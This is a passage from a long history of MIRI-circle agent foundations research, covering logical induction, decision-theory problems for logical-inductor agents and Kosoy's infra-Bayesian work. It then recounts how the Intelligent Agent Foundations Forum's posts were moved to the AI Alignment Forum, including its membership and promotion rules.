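Suppose trader number 3 could exploit this market with a budget of $4. Its net worth would then have no upper limit. The firm contains that trader at a weight of 1/2⁷, or 1/128, so the trader's contribution to the firm would also have no upper limit, and the other traders' losses could reduce the firm's gains by at most $2. The firm would therefore exploit the market too. But the firm always gains less than $1, so no such trader exists.

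For example, if the firm has only one trader, which orders 10 × (0.70 − price) shares in a sentence, the trader buys two shares at 50 cents and sells one at 80 cents. At 70 cents it does nothing, so the market-maker sets the price there and the trader can't make money. In effect, the reasoner has learned to give the sentence the trader's probability of 70%.

With many traders and sentences, the market-maker has to set all the prices at once. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a rule that raises the price of whatever the firm buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm doesn't trade, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, where it can't gain. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation to these prices by trying one list after another.

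The theorem applies only if a small change in price causes a small change in traders' orders. Without this requirement, a trader could buy the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, and so would place an order at every price. The same requirement made reflective oracles possible.

A participant in a later discussion thought that the paper should have credited "defensive forecasting", an older technique in which a forecaster chooses probabilities that a gambler can't beat. The paper's method was new in that the bets were on sentences of logic, and a theorem-prover slowly revealed the answers.

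### What a logical inductor learns

Suppose a program prints a list of easily stated theorems whose proofs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on, with the seventh taking a million days. A logical inductor nevertheless learns to give the nth theorem a probability close to 1 by day n. If it kept pricing the theorems too low, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy another. The trader's profits would count however long the waits were, because the criterion sets no deadline.

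Suppose the sentence on day n is "digit number 10ⁿ of pi is a 7". An efficient trader doesn't have time to compute that digit by day n. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell these shares, pay out $1 on about one in ten, and make an average of 5 cents per share. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient program can find a pattern in the digits. If a program can find one, it will trade on the pattern and prices will come to reflect it.

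A logical inductor can also form beliefs about its own beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a perfect brain scanner who asks how likely you think the claim "You will assign this claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow" is to be true. If you become confident that it is true, you should expect the scanner to prove you wrong, but if you become confident that it is false, you have reason to think it is true. A logical inductor's probability for such a sentence settles so close to 80% that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below.

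Logical induction bears on the self-trust problem that Löb's theorem created for agents that rely on proof. On the supposition that it will later assign a sentence a probability above 95%, a logical inductor now assigns that sentence a probability of roughly 95% or higher, except for paradoxical sentences, where its later probability could be predictably wrong. It also becomes confident that PA has no contradiction with a proof of up to n characters, for larger and larger n. It never becomes certain that PA has no contradiction at all, because PA can't prove this and a logical inductor's probability for an unprovable sentence always stays below 1.

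All these results concern what happens eventually, and *Logical Induction* proves that no program can calculate how long one has to wait. Such a program would give a deadline by which the price of any provable sentence must have passed 90 cents, another for 99 cents, and so on. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while watching the sentence's price. Either the search would find a proof or the price would miss a deadline, because the price of an unprovable sentence never approaches $1. The test would therefore decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which no program can do in general.

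Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm impractical and compared it to Solomonoff induction, an ideal that one can relate practical methods to. The algorithm has no way to focus on questions that matter for a decision. They suggested trying a small version on a limited subject, with simple traders and a fast way to find approximate prices, but left others to test whether this would work.

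A contributor also objected to the criterion itself, proving that a trader can exploit the prices a logical inductor converges to if they are used unchanged from the first day. It seems odd that the beliefs good reasoning leads to should fail a standard of good reasoning. Another participant replied that fixed prices can meet even a weaker standard only if someone has tailored them to one particular list of theorems. As that participant remembered the result, an algorithm that must work for any list meets the weaker standard exactly when it meets the original one. The reply seems adequate, because a reasoner that starts with the right answers isn't learning anything.

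### Untaken actions

Logical induction is a way for an agent to form beliefs, and the forum's contributors also wanted to know how such an agent should act. A supporter of the research reported that agents using logical inductors sometimes learned sensible beliefs about their own actions. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, April 2017) described two ways these agents go wrong: they can't observe the results of actions they don't take, and they can't set aside what they have computed.

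His example of an untaken action came from a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. The agent uses its logical inductor to estimate the expected value of taking each note, then takes the one with the higher estimate. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and uses it to keep the estimate for the $5 note at $5, which is correct, and the estimate for the $10 note at zero. The agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $10 note applied only if the agent took it, so they are void and the trader loses nothing. The trader can repeat this every day forever.

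A reader, William_S, asked whether such a rich trader represented the real difficulty, and suggested that giving other traders enough money might keep the probability of each action above some minimum. Sam Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't help, because a conditional bet loses money only if the agent takes the action. He agreed that the example was a worst case, chosen because the ordinary behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse, but he expected very capable agents to face real problems of this kind. The example shows that the criterion doesn't guarantee a good choice, but it doesn't show how often a typical logical inductor would choose badly.

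One remedy is exploration. Whenever the agent thinks it has less than, say, a 1% chance of taking an action, it takes that action. This tests its bets on both notes, and it learns to take the $10 about 99% of the time. Garrabrant noted that this could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, since some of the actions it tries will be terrible.

He thought a larger problem was that an action may have different results when an agent takes it as an experiment. Suppose the agent receives the note it takes plus $100 times the probability that its own logical inductor gave to its taking the $5. An agent that almost always takes the $5 gets about $105. But the probability is already fixed on any given day, so switching to the $10 always brings $5 more. The agent discovers this through exploration, starts taking the $10 almost every time, and ends up with about $11.

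The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to copy the agent's choice. Suppose each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5. If both start by cooperating, the opponent can't predict the agent's random defections, so the agent gets $5 each time it randomly defects. The agent learns to defect more often, the opponent learns to expect this, and they end up with $1 each.

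Slepnev commented that agents with a halting oracle don't need an explicit rule to make them consider every action, so the trouble with the two notes might come from the approximation rather than the theory. Eisenstat agreed that one could fix that example by having the logical inductor give probability 1 to anything already proved. He added that the example stood for harder cases, in which the agent can't prove what its actions will lead to and has to generalise from experience, and he thought those cases would need new ideas.

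*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* prompted a series of posts about exploration. One, in August 2017, proposed exploring less and less often without ever stopping. An agent that explored on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would explore 11 times in the first 1,024 days and only 21 times in the first million or so. This reduces the danger, but in the case with the $100 payment the agent still learns the wrong lesson from its rare experiments. By March 2018 another post had described a difficulty with the proposal. An October 2017 post considered predictable exploration. If others can foresee an experiment, they can respond to it as they would to a deliberate choice, so the agent learns what would happen if it made that choice deliberately.

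### Setting aside what one has computed

Garrabrant's other obstacle resembles the coin-toss game that motivates updateless decision theory, except that the agent's private information comes from its computations. Suppose the agent learns the value of a random bit, 0 or 1, long before a powerful predictor does. The agent then takes $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives $100 multiplied by the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the $5 had the bit been 0.

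| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take $5 on 0 and $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that learns from experience ends up always taking the $10, because taking the $5 when the bit is 0 costs it $5 and brings nothing in return, and when the bit is 1 it can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0. But before learning the bit, it would have committed to taking the $5 on 0 if it could. An agent that can rewrite itself would therefore want to switch to a different decision theory, which MIRI considered a serious fault.

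Garrabrant thought such situations were common. A person who is sometimes trusted with secrets may refuse to answer certain questions even when they have no secret to keep. This is a little rude, but it means that their refusal gives nothing away when they do have one. If a poker player bets heavily only with good cards, other players soon stop calling those bets.

UDT would go back to the agent's "prior", its beliefs before any observation, but a logical inductor has no suitable prior. Its first-day prices reflect almost no mathematics, so an agent relying on them wouldn't know what its own program did. Its latest prices already take the bit into account. Using prices from a day in between is a compromise, and the theory doesn't specify which day to use.

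Some contributors therefore looked for a way to reason about mathematics from a fixed prior. But in January 2016 Demski had shown that if a reasoner with an ordinary computable prior updates on theorems as they are proved, a "troll" who chooses the order can push its probability for a sentence up and down forever, using only true theorems. Two years later Demski wrote up a solution by Eisenstat, in which the reasoner treats each theorem as a random draw from the true sentences. Every sentence has a fixed chance of being drawn next, so the reasoner's probability for a sentence it hasn't ruled out can't fall below that chance. The same is true of the sentence's negation, which limits how far a troll can move the probability in either direction. Eisenstat's prior gave the reasoner a starting point to return to, but it lacked logical induction's guarantees about learning patterns quickly. It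 also didn't settle how much mathematics an updateless agent should ignore.

### Kosoy's separate line

Vanessa Kosoy approached the same questions through the theory of hard computational problems instead of logic and proof. In August 2016, a month before *Logical Induction* appeared, she and Alex Appel published *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*. The paper covers questions drawn at random from a large family, such as "does the smaller prime factor of this number end in a 3?" If the number is the product of two random primes with hundreds of digits each, nobody knows a fast way to answer this. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so a sensible estimate is 25%.

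An estimator is optimal, in Kosoy and Appel's sense, if no other efficient program has a noticeably smaller average squared error as the problems get larger. Always answering 25% gives an average error of

0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875,

while always answering 50% gives 0.25. If factoring is as hard as people believe, and nothing short of factoring reveals the last digit, no efficient program can do noticeably better than 0.1875. They showed that optimal estimates obey versions of many ordinary rules of probability. Their most general proof that such estimators exist has to supply the program with a little extra information for each size of problem.

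Garrabrant's criterion covers every sentence in a formal language but guarantees only that a reasoner will eventually do well on a given sequence of sentences. Kosoy's covers one family of questions at a time and measures average error at each problem size. Her approach is closer to how computer scientists study algorithms and cryptography, but someone must specify how the questions arise.

Kosoy's 2017 paper *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* is about theories that describe only part of the world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the forecaster might see. An "incomplete model" is a set of probability distributions, which leaves open whatever they disagree on. For example, a model might put the chance of rain tomorrow between 20% and 60% and place no constraint on the wind. She adapted the betting argument from logical induction to construct a forecaster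 that uses a list of incomplete models. If reality fits any model on the list, the forecasts come to fit that model too. This matters for any agent in a world more complicated than itself, since none of its complete hypotheses is likely to be true.

In July 2018, Kosoy set out a wider programme in *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*. She proposed to judge agents by their regret, which is the reward the best available policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. If the best policy would have earned 1,000 points and the agent earned 970, its regret is 30. A useful theorem would show that the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. No agent can achieve this if a single wrong step may ruin everything, so she also studied agents that hand risky decisions to a human adviser until they have learned enough.

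This changes how one treats the forum's puzzles about prediction. Kosoy considered agents that meet a problem many times and learn which policy works best, whereas most earlier work on decision theory asked what an agent should do in a single case it had analysed completely. In a later exchange, a defender of her approach, apparently Kosoy herself, argued that if it can be proved in learning theory that no agent can have some property, an agent built out of logic won't have it either. The defender concluded that researchers should state the property they want before choosing an algorithm. The other researcher agreed that repetition solves many of MIRI's problems, but didn't want to have to train an agent on those exact problems first. This is a reasonable worry for decisions that come up only once, but an agent that has never faced anything similar has little basis for its beliefs about what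 would follow from its actions, as Garrabrant's example of the two notes showed.

### Later work on both lines

Logical induction has remained a theoretical standard, and people working on decision theory continued to study both obstacles. Posts from 2023 and 2024 still linked to Garrabrant's. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer applied a similar idea directly to choices. Each competing hypothesis recommends an option and predicts a reward, and the agent has to keep testing hypotheses that predict more than it expects to get. A hypothesis loses influence if the rewards repeatedly fall short of its predictions. This deals with the rich trader in Garrabrant's example, whose claims about the $10 were never tested, but it requires the agent to actually try options, which carries risks. Demski was still working on updateless agents in 2025.

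Beginning in 2020, Kosoy and Appel developed incomplete models into a theory of choice called infra-Bayesianism. Their agent picks the policy with the highest expected reward under whichever distribution in its set is worst for that policy. Suppose the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. Going out without an umbrella is worth 10 points if it stays dry and nothing if it rains, and carrying one is worth 7 points either way. If the chance of rain is 60%, going without averages only 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, so the agent takes the umbrella. Kosoy and Appel argued that agents of this kind can also act updatelessly, because when they learn from an observation, they keep track of what happens in the cases they didn't observe. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), they proved limits on regret for agents that make repeated decisions with such models. A drawback of this approach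 is that an agent with a very wide set of distributions may give up a good deal of reward to protect itself against unlikely ones.

By August 2026, researchers studying reflective oracles had reached the same problem of partial theories. Kusum's result on learning part of a pattern also applies to classifying items without a theory of which items will come next, even if an adversary chooses them.

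## How the forum was closed and its posts were moved

In July 2018, LessWrong's developers announced a successor to the old site, which was hard to maintain and hard for newcomers to join. Agent foundations had also become one of several approaches to AI alignment, and the developers wanted people working on the others to be able to talk to MIRI's circle in the same place.

New software would have solved the first two problems, and MIRI could have kept the forum's name and rules. Only the third required a different kind of forum, because the old rules excluded most reports of progress in machine learning. Later that year, 34 people invited to test the new site answered a survey about what they wanted to read there. On the survey's scale, 4 meant that they would like a given kind of post every week or two if the site had one new post a day, and 5 meant that they would like it to make up a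 third of all posts. Theoretical research like MIRI's averaged 4.4, and machine learning research like that of the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind averaged 4.2. These respondents wanted both kinds of research, but the developers had chosen whom to invite.

Some of the forum's main writers had also begun to leave it. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their environment, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) cited eight of their own online posts. Two of the three from 2017 had appeared on the forum, but all five from 2018 were on LessWrong. The sample is small, since they cited only what the survey needed, but it fits the complaint made late in the forum's life that most researchers were already posting on LessWrong instead.

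At the launch in October, the developers also argued that no existing site suited a discussion among the whole field, which they put at 50 to 100 people. They said that where discussion did take place, it was unclear how much background a writer could expect readers to have. This was true of LessWrong but less true of the old forum, which Fallenstein had set up partly so that authors could assume that background, though a researcher at DeepMind might not have shared it.

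### The closed beta

For several months before the July announcement, the LessWrong team and the people who ran the forum had discussed reusing LessWrong's code. The developers then spent a couple of weeks preparing a closed beta, a trial version on which only invited researchers could post. The EA Forum's wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum* dates the announcement of the beta to 10 July 2018. The developers wanted to find bugs, but they were more interested in whether researchers liked the general approach. To give the site content, they copied over some LessWrong posts and invited a few people to write new ones.

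People on MIRI's summer fellowship spent a day writing up ideas they had been thinking about, and so many posts appeared at once that a reader asked whether they were imports. The organisers hadn't expected many to finish, because they had got about two posts the year before. They published the posts together so that the fellows would comment on one another's work, but the fellows did so less than the organisers had hoped. Several readers said that they couldn't digest so much at once and that each author would have got more discussion if the posts had been spread out.

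A contributor to the old forum had more specific complaints, about mathematics. On the old site a post was plain text, with each formula typed in LaTeX between dollar signs. An author could write in a separate LaTeX program and paste the result into the forum with only a little tidying. The new site had a visual editor that treated each formula as a separate object and gave the author no access to the underlying text. The contributor found that:

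- if a formula box held only macros (abbreviations that an author defines once and uses in later formulas), it became invisible and nobody could edit it again;
- a pasted copy of a formula stayed linked to the original, so changing one changed the other, and the author saw this only after saving;
- the cursor wouldn't go to the end of a paragraph that finished with a formula, unless it was already there;
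- the search function ignored whatever was inside formulas;
- formulas in a copied passage turned into useless plain text.

The linked copies had made the contributor "doubt my sanity". The contributor also expected some posts to grow into papers, and copying every formula by hand would slow that down.

The developers took the reports seriously but could not fix everything. The linked copies involved someone else's LaTeX library, so fixing them might not be easy. The developers were unsure about adding a separate field for macros, because it would only distract most LessWrong authors, but said they could add one for the research site alone. Their workaround for copied passages was to copy two whole blocks of text instead of one, then delete the extra block.

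Their general solution was to let authors avoid the visual editor. They promised that within a few weeks LaTeX would work in markdown, the plain-text notation the old forum had used, and later reported that it did. By the launch, an author could switch to markdown in the account settings, paste in a whole post and see the formulas displayed correctly. This roughly restored the old way of writing, which answered the contributor's main complaint. Newcomers who didn't know about the setting still started with the visual editor.

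The contributor also couldn't find a way to delete anything. The developers replied that an author could hide a published post by turning it back into a draft, and that a delete button would follow. They had deliberately left out comment deletion because the replies underneath would be hard to display. They planned to allow it for comments without replies, and in the meantime an author could edit a comment to remove all its text.

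### Launch and import

LessWrong's lead developer, Oliver Habryka, announced the launch in a guest post on MIRI's blog, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, writing that the site was ready after two months of open beta. The EA Forum's entry dates the launch to 29 October 2018, so the open beta must have begun around the end of August, after about seven weeks of closed testing. The launch came sixteen weeks after the first announcement.

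Habryka wrote that the new site would replace the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to bring technical discussion of alignment into one place, and that his team planned to shut the old site down "over the coming weeks". The team had worked with MIRI to import all of the forum's content and make sure every old address led to the corresponding page on the new site. Contributors should already have received an email explaining how their work would be imported, and anyone who hadn't could write to the team through a chat box on the new site. It isn't clear whether authors could refuse to have their work imported.

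In the same announcement Habryka described the forum as something MIRI had built and maintained "for the past two years". This is wrong, because the forum had been open to outside contributors for three years and seven months, and its members had been posting for almost four years. The July announcement had used the vaguer phrase "the past few years", so "two" was probably a slip. It would put the forum's beginning in the autumn of 2016, after its contributors had written their papers on reflective oracles and logical induction.

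### A date hidden in the addresses

Each imported post got a new address containing a string of 24 characters. For a post on evidential decision theory called "Exploiting EDT", the string is 5bd75cc58225bf0670374e7d. Posts written on LessWrong itself have shorter strings, of 17 characters, that mix capital and small letters. The longer form matches the identifiers that MongoDB, a widely used database program, creates for new records. These are written in hexadecimal, a way of writing numbers with sixteen digits, in which the letters a to f stand for 10 to 15. The string has three parts:

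| Characters | What they record | Value for "Exploiting EDT" |
|---|---|---|
| 5bd75cc5 | Seconds since the start of 1970 (UTC) | 1,540,840,645 |
| 8225bf0670 | A marker for the program that created the record | – |
| 374e7d | A counter that goes up by one with each new record | 3,624,573 |

The first part converts to 17,833 days and 69,445 seconds, which gives a date of 29 October 2018 and a time of 19:17:25 UTC. The database record therefore dates from the day of the launch, at 12:17 pm in California.

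The date also supports the assumption that this is a MongoDB identifier. Eight hexadecimal characters can represent any second in a period of about 136 years, or nearly 50,000 days. If the characters meant something else, they would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching the launch date.

The identifiers of the other imported posts begin with the same eight characters, so the program that prepared the import created them within a single second. The whole import may have taken longer, since a program can assign identifiers before it writes the records, and the developers may have deleted earlier trial runs. But the records that readers see today date from the launch, even though the two teams had planned the move well in advance.

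### Following an old link

Every post on the old forum had a number at the end of its address. The address of "Exploiting EDT", for example, ended in "item?id=32". To forward a reader from there, the new site had to redirect requests for the old domain to the new one and replace the number 32 with the new 24-character string.

At some point after the move, links to the old forum stopped working. Hebbar regretted this in *Vivek Hebbar's Shortform*, a running thread of brief notes on LessWrong, because it left many posts on decision theory full of broken links. Someone from LessWrong replied that they had definitely set up forwarding and guessed that something had broken in the previous few months. Another participant traced the fault using the old link to "Exploiting EDT". It led to the new domain but kept the ending "item?id=32", which did not match any page there. The team fixed the problem,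 and the participant confirmed that the old links worked again, including links to individual comments.

According to EA Forum, Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, built the new site. Many links to the old forum depend on somebody maintaining the forwarding. MIRI's contributors linked to one another's posts constantly, and a digest like Fallenstein's is mostly links. Papers contain the old addresses too. Demski and Garrabrant cited two posts by their old numbers in a version of *Embedded Agency* that also cites work from June 2019, at least seven months after the new site launched. They misnamed the old forum the "Intelligent Agents Foundation Forum", which makes it harder to find by name.

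If forwarding fails again, a reader may be able to work out the new address by hand. The counter for number 32 is 3,624,573, which is 3,624,541 more than 32. Subtracting 3,624,541 from the counter for *Welcome!*, the forum's first post, gives number 1, as expected if the import program went through the old posts in order. A reader with an old link could therefore try the following, using Garrabrant's "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory" as an example.

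1. Take the number at the end of the old address, which is 1399.
2. Add 3,624,541, which gives 3,625,940.
3. Convert the result to hexadecimal with a calculator. It becomes 3753d4.
4. Put 5bd75cc58225bf0670 in front. The full string is 5bd75cc58225bf06703753d4.
5. Replace the string in the address of any post on the AI Alignment Forum with this one.

The rule is based on two posts from the beginning of the numbering, which can't rule out a gap later on. If the import skipped even one deleted item after number 32, every later address would be off by one. The two posts that Demski and Garrabrant cited are a good test because their numbers are much higher. One is Demski's "Stable Pointers to Value", number 1622, for which the rule predicts a string ending in 3754b3. If both predictions are right, there are no gaps up to at least number 2017. If not, searching by title is safer, and web archives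 hold copies of some of the old pages.

The old numbers also give a rough upper limit on the forum's size. Unless the software reused numbers, members and outsiders had contributed at most about 1,600 items when Demski's post appeared in 2017, probably including comments. Fallenstein's ten latest posts average two comments each, and at that rate 1,622 items would be about 540 posts and 1,080 comments. One author is a weak basis for an estimate, but the forum more likely had hundreds of posts than thousands.

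The date the old site went offline is less clear. It was still running on the day of the launch, when the developers listed it among the places that hosted alignment research, and it was gone by the time Hebbar's correspondents discussed forwarding. Habryka's plan suggests November or December 2018, but such plans often slip, and the move may have run into 2019. Demski and Garrabrant's citations don't settle the date, because an old address would have worked either on the original site or through forwarding.

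### What came across

The text of the posts and the discussions below them seem to have survived well. *Welcome!* still has its list of planned work, its acknowledgements and its first replies. The administrators' draft of the admission rules also survives, with the added comment that set the threshold at two Likes. The new software labels the draft "Personal Blog", LessWrong's term for posts that its moderators haven't put on the front page. The move also returned the forum's work to LessWrong, where MIRI had taken it from, since LessWrong's readers can open the imported posts there.

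The moved posts are still credited to their authors, but under LessWrong usernames. Taylor's posts, for example, appear under "jessicata", so a reader who comes from one of Taylor's papers and doesn't know the username has to find out that jessicata is Taylor.

The dates on the imported posts are less reliable. The import may sometimes have used the date of a post's last edit instead of its publication date. This could explain the late dates on both LaVictoire's welcome post and Slepnev's post about modal fixed points, but nobody seems to have confirmed it. The dates of early comments and of links from other sites are better evidence of who had an idea first.

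The import may have damaged some formulas. In a plain-text copy of *Welcome!*, the sentence about the optimality of UDT contains the words "there is an such that", with the symbol for the proof length missing. The symbol may instead have been lost when the text was copied, since the contributor in the closed beta had found that copying a passage damaged its formulas. A gap like this in a copy doesn't necessarily mean that the author left something out, and the post itself may contain the missing symbol.

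It is also unclear what happened to the Likes. Imported posts have scores, mostly low, as one would expect from a small membership, but LessWrong's voters may have added to them since. A score of 3 could come from three members' Likes in 2015 or from one person's strong vote in 2020.

Outsiders' contributions were most at risk, because even a perfect import could save only the links to their articles. If an author later closed the blog that held an article, the article was lost. It is unknown whether the import included links that never got the two Likes they needed.

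## How the AI Alignment Forum changed the rules

The new forum had outsiders publish on LessWrong, so their articles no longer depended on blogs that might close. The two sites share a database and accounts, and the AI Alignment Forum is in effect a filtered view of LessWrong that leaves out most of its content.

### Members, copies and two scores

According to EA Forum, a few administrators chose the members during the closed beta, when the site was still called the Alignment Forum, and only members could post or comment. For the launch, the developers planned to have four moderators who could invite people, one each from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The developers expected these moderators to know the researchers around them better than the developers themselves did.

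The software copied all of the members' posts and comments to LessWrong, where anyone with an account could reply. Those replies appeared on the forum only if someone promoted them. In the beta only administrators could do this, but by the launch any member could.

Each post and comment on the forum also had two scores, which LessWrong calls "karma". LessWrong showed a main score that combined the votes from both sites and, beside it, a smaller one that counted only forum members' votes. If a comment got 30 points from LessWrong's ordinary readers and 1 from a member, LessWrong would show 31 and 1. If a member promoted the comment to the forum, the forum would show only the 1.

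### The outsider's path

Suppose the logic student who found two proof-searching programs that fail to cooperate had found them in November 2018 instead of spring 2015. She would have gone through these steps:

1. She publishes the whole write-up on LessWrong, formulas included. Everyone can read it immediately, and anyone with an account can vote on it and reply.
2. Somebody with the power to promote posts notices it and moves it to the forum.
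3. She still owns the post, and can now answer members' comments on the forum itself.
4. She comments on members' posts through LessWrong, and members promote the comments they find useful.
5. If members promote her work often and give it enough karma, the software recommends her to the moderators as a possible member. Habryka described this as automatic, but the moderators still decide.

| | Old forum, 2015 | AI Alignment Forum, 2018 |
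|---|---|---|
| Who sees her work at first | Members | Everyone, on LessWrong |
| Who can answer at first | Nobody, until a member Likes it | Anyone with a LessWrong account |
| What puts it in front of the forum's readers | Two Likes | One promotion |
| What earns membership | A few good links, then an invitation | Repeated promotion and members' karma, then an invitation |

The biggest improvement was for newcomers taking their first steps toward membership. On the old forum, a student whom the members ignored got no readers or replies. Under the new rules, that student could still get both on LessWrong. Admission changed less, because a small group of insiders still decided whom to admit and published no exact standard.

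Promotion was also less dependable than the design suggests. Any member could promote a comment, and the software promoted one automatically when a member replied to it from the forum. But at one stage only eight people, including Garrabrant, Demski and Habryka, could promote a post, and other members could only suggest one. A LessWrong author complained that the moderators had promoted one of his posts but not three others he considered more relevant, and he couldn't tell whether they had rejected those three or never looked at them. One moderator admitted that he promoted posts "pretty haphazardly" and had perhaps never promoted one he didn't already know about.

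Not everyone became a member by being promoted. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum?*, a moderator listed three usual routes: writing good comments on LessWrong that members promote, doing alignment work that the moderator already knows and thinks is good, and attending an event where the organisers want participants to become members. The second and third favour people who already have connections in the field.

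### Ranks on LessWrong

The strongest complaint about the beta came from a LessWrong reader who had no wish to join the forum. On LessWrong, the Greek letter omega (Ω) marked forum members' contributions and votes. The reader hated seeing people sorted so openly by status, and asked the developers to "at least hide our lack of worth from us". The old forum had ranks too, but only on its own site, while the new one displayed them on LessWrong, where users had been on a more equal footing.

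The member score is informative because people who work on proofs are better judges of a proof than people who merely enjoyed the post. It also shows newcomers what members think of their work. But the developers could have met most of the objection by showing the score only to readers who asked for it. Another reader imagined a version of LessWrong where everybody could choose whose votes to count, with the forum's members as one option, so that the omega would have been a filter rather than a rank.

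The developers restricted membership mainly to attract researchers who wouldn't otherwise take part. One administrator later wrote that nearly all the researchers they consulted had refused to join an open forum, because discussion on most open forums was so poor. Nobody else can check the developers' account of these private conversations, but it is plausible, because people with little time have good reason to prefer a forum where they expect most comments to be worth reading.

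The same administrator argued that the forum needed LessWrong just as much. Earlier forums for alignment research had usually failed because too few people kept visiting, and many of the researchers the developers most wanted already read LessWrong. The old forum fits that description fairly well, since it had little discussion and its writers were moving to LessWrong. In the survey of people invited to the beta, 34 respondents rated how the connection with LessWrong would affect their contributions, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The average was 3.7, and only one person answered below 3. But the survey gives little evidence about researchers who disliked LessWrong enough to stay away.

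### Forecast and traffic

The AI Alignment Forum launched with 50 to 100 members, and the developers expected that number to grow slowly. They welcomed anything a researcher might say to a colleague in the lab or to someone at a workshop, which was a much looser standard than the old forum's.

The survey suggests that this suited the people they had invited. Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions scored 4.1 out of 5, close behind theory (4.4) and machine learning research (4.2). Summaries of earlier work scored 3.7. Forecasts of when general AI would arrive scored only 2.2, meaning respondents wanted to see one every few months.

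The respondents also predicted how much they would write themselves, for a total of 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day. The average respondent expected to write a post about every five weeks and a comment about every eleven days. The developers promised to report after a year on how accurate these predictions were, but no such report seems to have appeared.

*Welcome & FAQ!*, which the administrators published as the forum approached its third anniversary, has the best figures for actual traffic. By then, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. That is about 1.9 posts and 8.7 comments a day over the 1,037 days from the launch to the end of August 2021. The predicted rates would have produced about 1,030 posts and 3,300 comments.

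The total may include posts and comments that the developers imported from the old forum. If they imported about 2,000 items, with two comments for every post, people wrote closer to 1.3 posts and 7.4 comments a day on the new forum. The total may also include older posts that the developers copied from LessWrong, so the number of new posts could have been close to the forecast, but the number of comments was almost certainly well above it. Neither figure can be used to check how accurately the respondents predicted their own writing, because several hundred people ended up contributing.

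Discussion was livelier than on the old forum, with about 4.5 comments per post, compared with two on Fallenstein's last ten posts. But the new forum also covered a wider range of subjects, some of them easier to comment on than provability logic.

### *Embedded Agency*

The developers opened the site with three "sequences", series of linked posts meant to introduce newcomers to the main approaches. The first, Garrabrant and Demski's *Embedded Agency*, drew heavily on research from the old forum. Rohin Shah, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, wrote and compiled one on value learning. Christiano's sequence explained iterated amplification, his plan for using machines that people already trust to help supervise other machines.

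"Embedded Agency" compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can think about the game as something entirely outside himself. Emmy acts in the real world, which contains her. Because she is smaller than the world, she can't hold a complete model of it in her head. She is also made of ordinary parts, which she or somebody else could alter. Most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei, and Garrabrant and Demski asked what a theory for Emmy would need.

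Garrabrant and Demski divided the difficulties into four groups. The part on decision theory discussed the $5 and $10 notes, the spurious proofs and updateless decision theory. "Embedded world-models" covered reasoning about a world too large to model completely, including the grain of truth problem, reflective oracles and logical uncertainty.

"Robust delegation" is the problem of how Emmy can get a more capable successor to pursue her goals, or how people can get a machine to pursue theirs. It includes corrigibility and the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses to self-trust. The last group, "subsystem alignment", is about keeping an agent's parts from working against it. It develops a fear that Taylor had described in her case for MIRI's research, that planning toward goals nobody intended might arise inside a system.

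The sequence therefore summarized the whole subject, as the digests of March 2015 had summarized three parts of it. It also changed how the subject looked to outsiders. LaVictoire had given newcomers a list of six topics, and it wasn't obvious why the same people should care about all of them. Garrabrant and Demski presented the topics as consequences of one fact, that an agent is part of its world.

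The sequence had mixed success as an introduction. *Welcome & FAQ!* lists the sequence's opening post among the forum's top-voted posts and puts the sequence first in a reading list for beginners. One beginner who followed that list literally in late 2021 started with the illustrated version and found it a confusing introduction to alignment, though he later came to appreciate it. The sequence explains why certain problems are hard, which may not be what readers need if they don't yet know why those problems matter.

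### A refused applicant

In spring 2021 a doctoral student working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, complained publicly about the admission process in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student reported applying three times without getting a reply. A collaborator who was already a member had published their joint review of interpretability research on the forum, but the student couldn't answer comments on it because the software let only a post's first author reply.

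An administrator apologised, promised to fix the software, and explained that the form wasn't really an application. The moderators looked at submissions when they next chose people to invite, but didn't reply to them. They had considered the student and decided not to offer membership for the time being. The administrator compared members to a journal's editors rather than its authors, since every member could promote other people's work.

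This is a reasonable defence of a high bar, but it doesn't justify leaving applicants to guess where the bar was. Even a participant who had used the forum for some time hadn't known that members regularly promoted comments from LessWrong. Visitors who weren't logged in saw a comment box they couldn't use, which the administrator said was another software fault.

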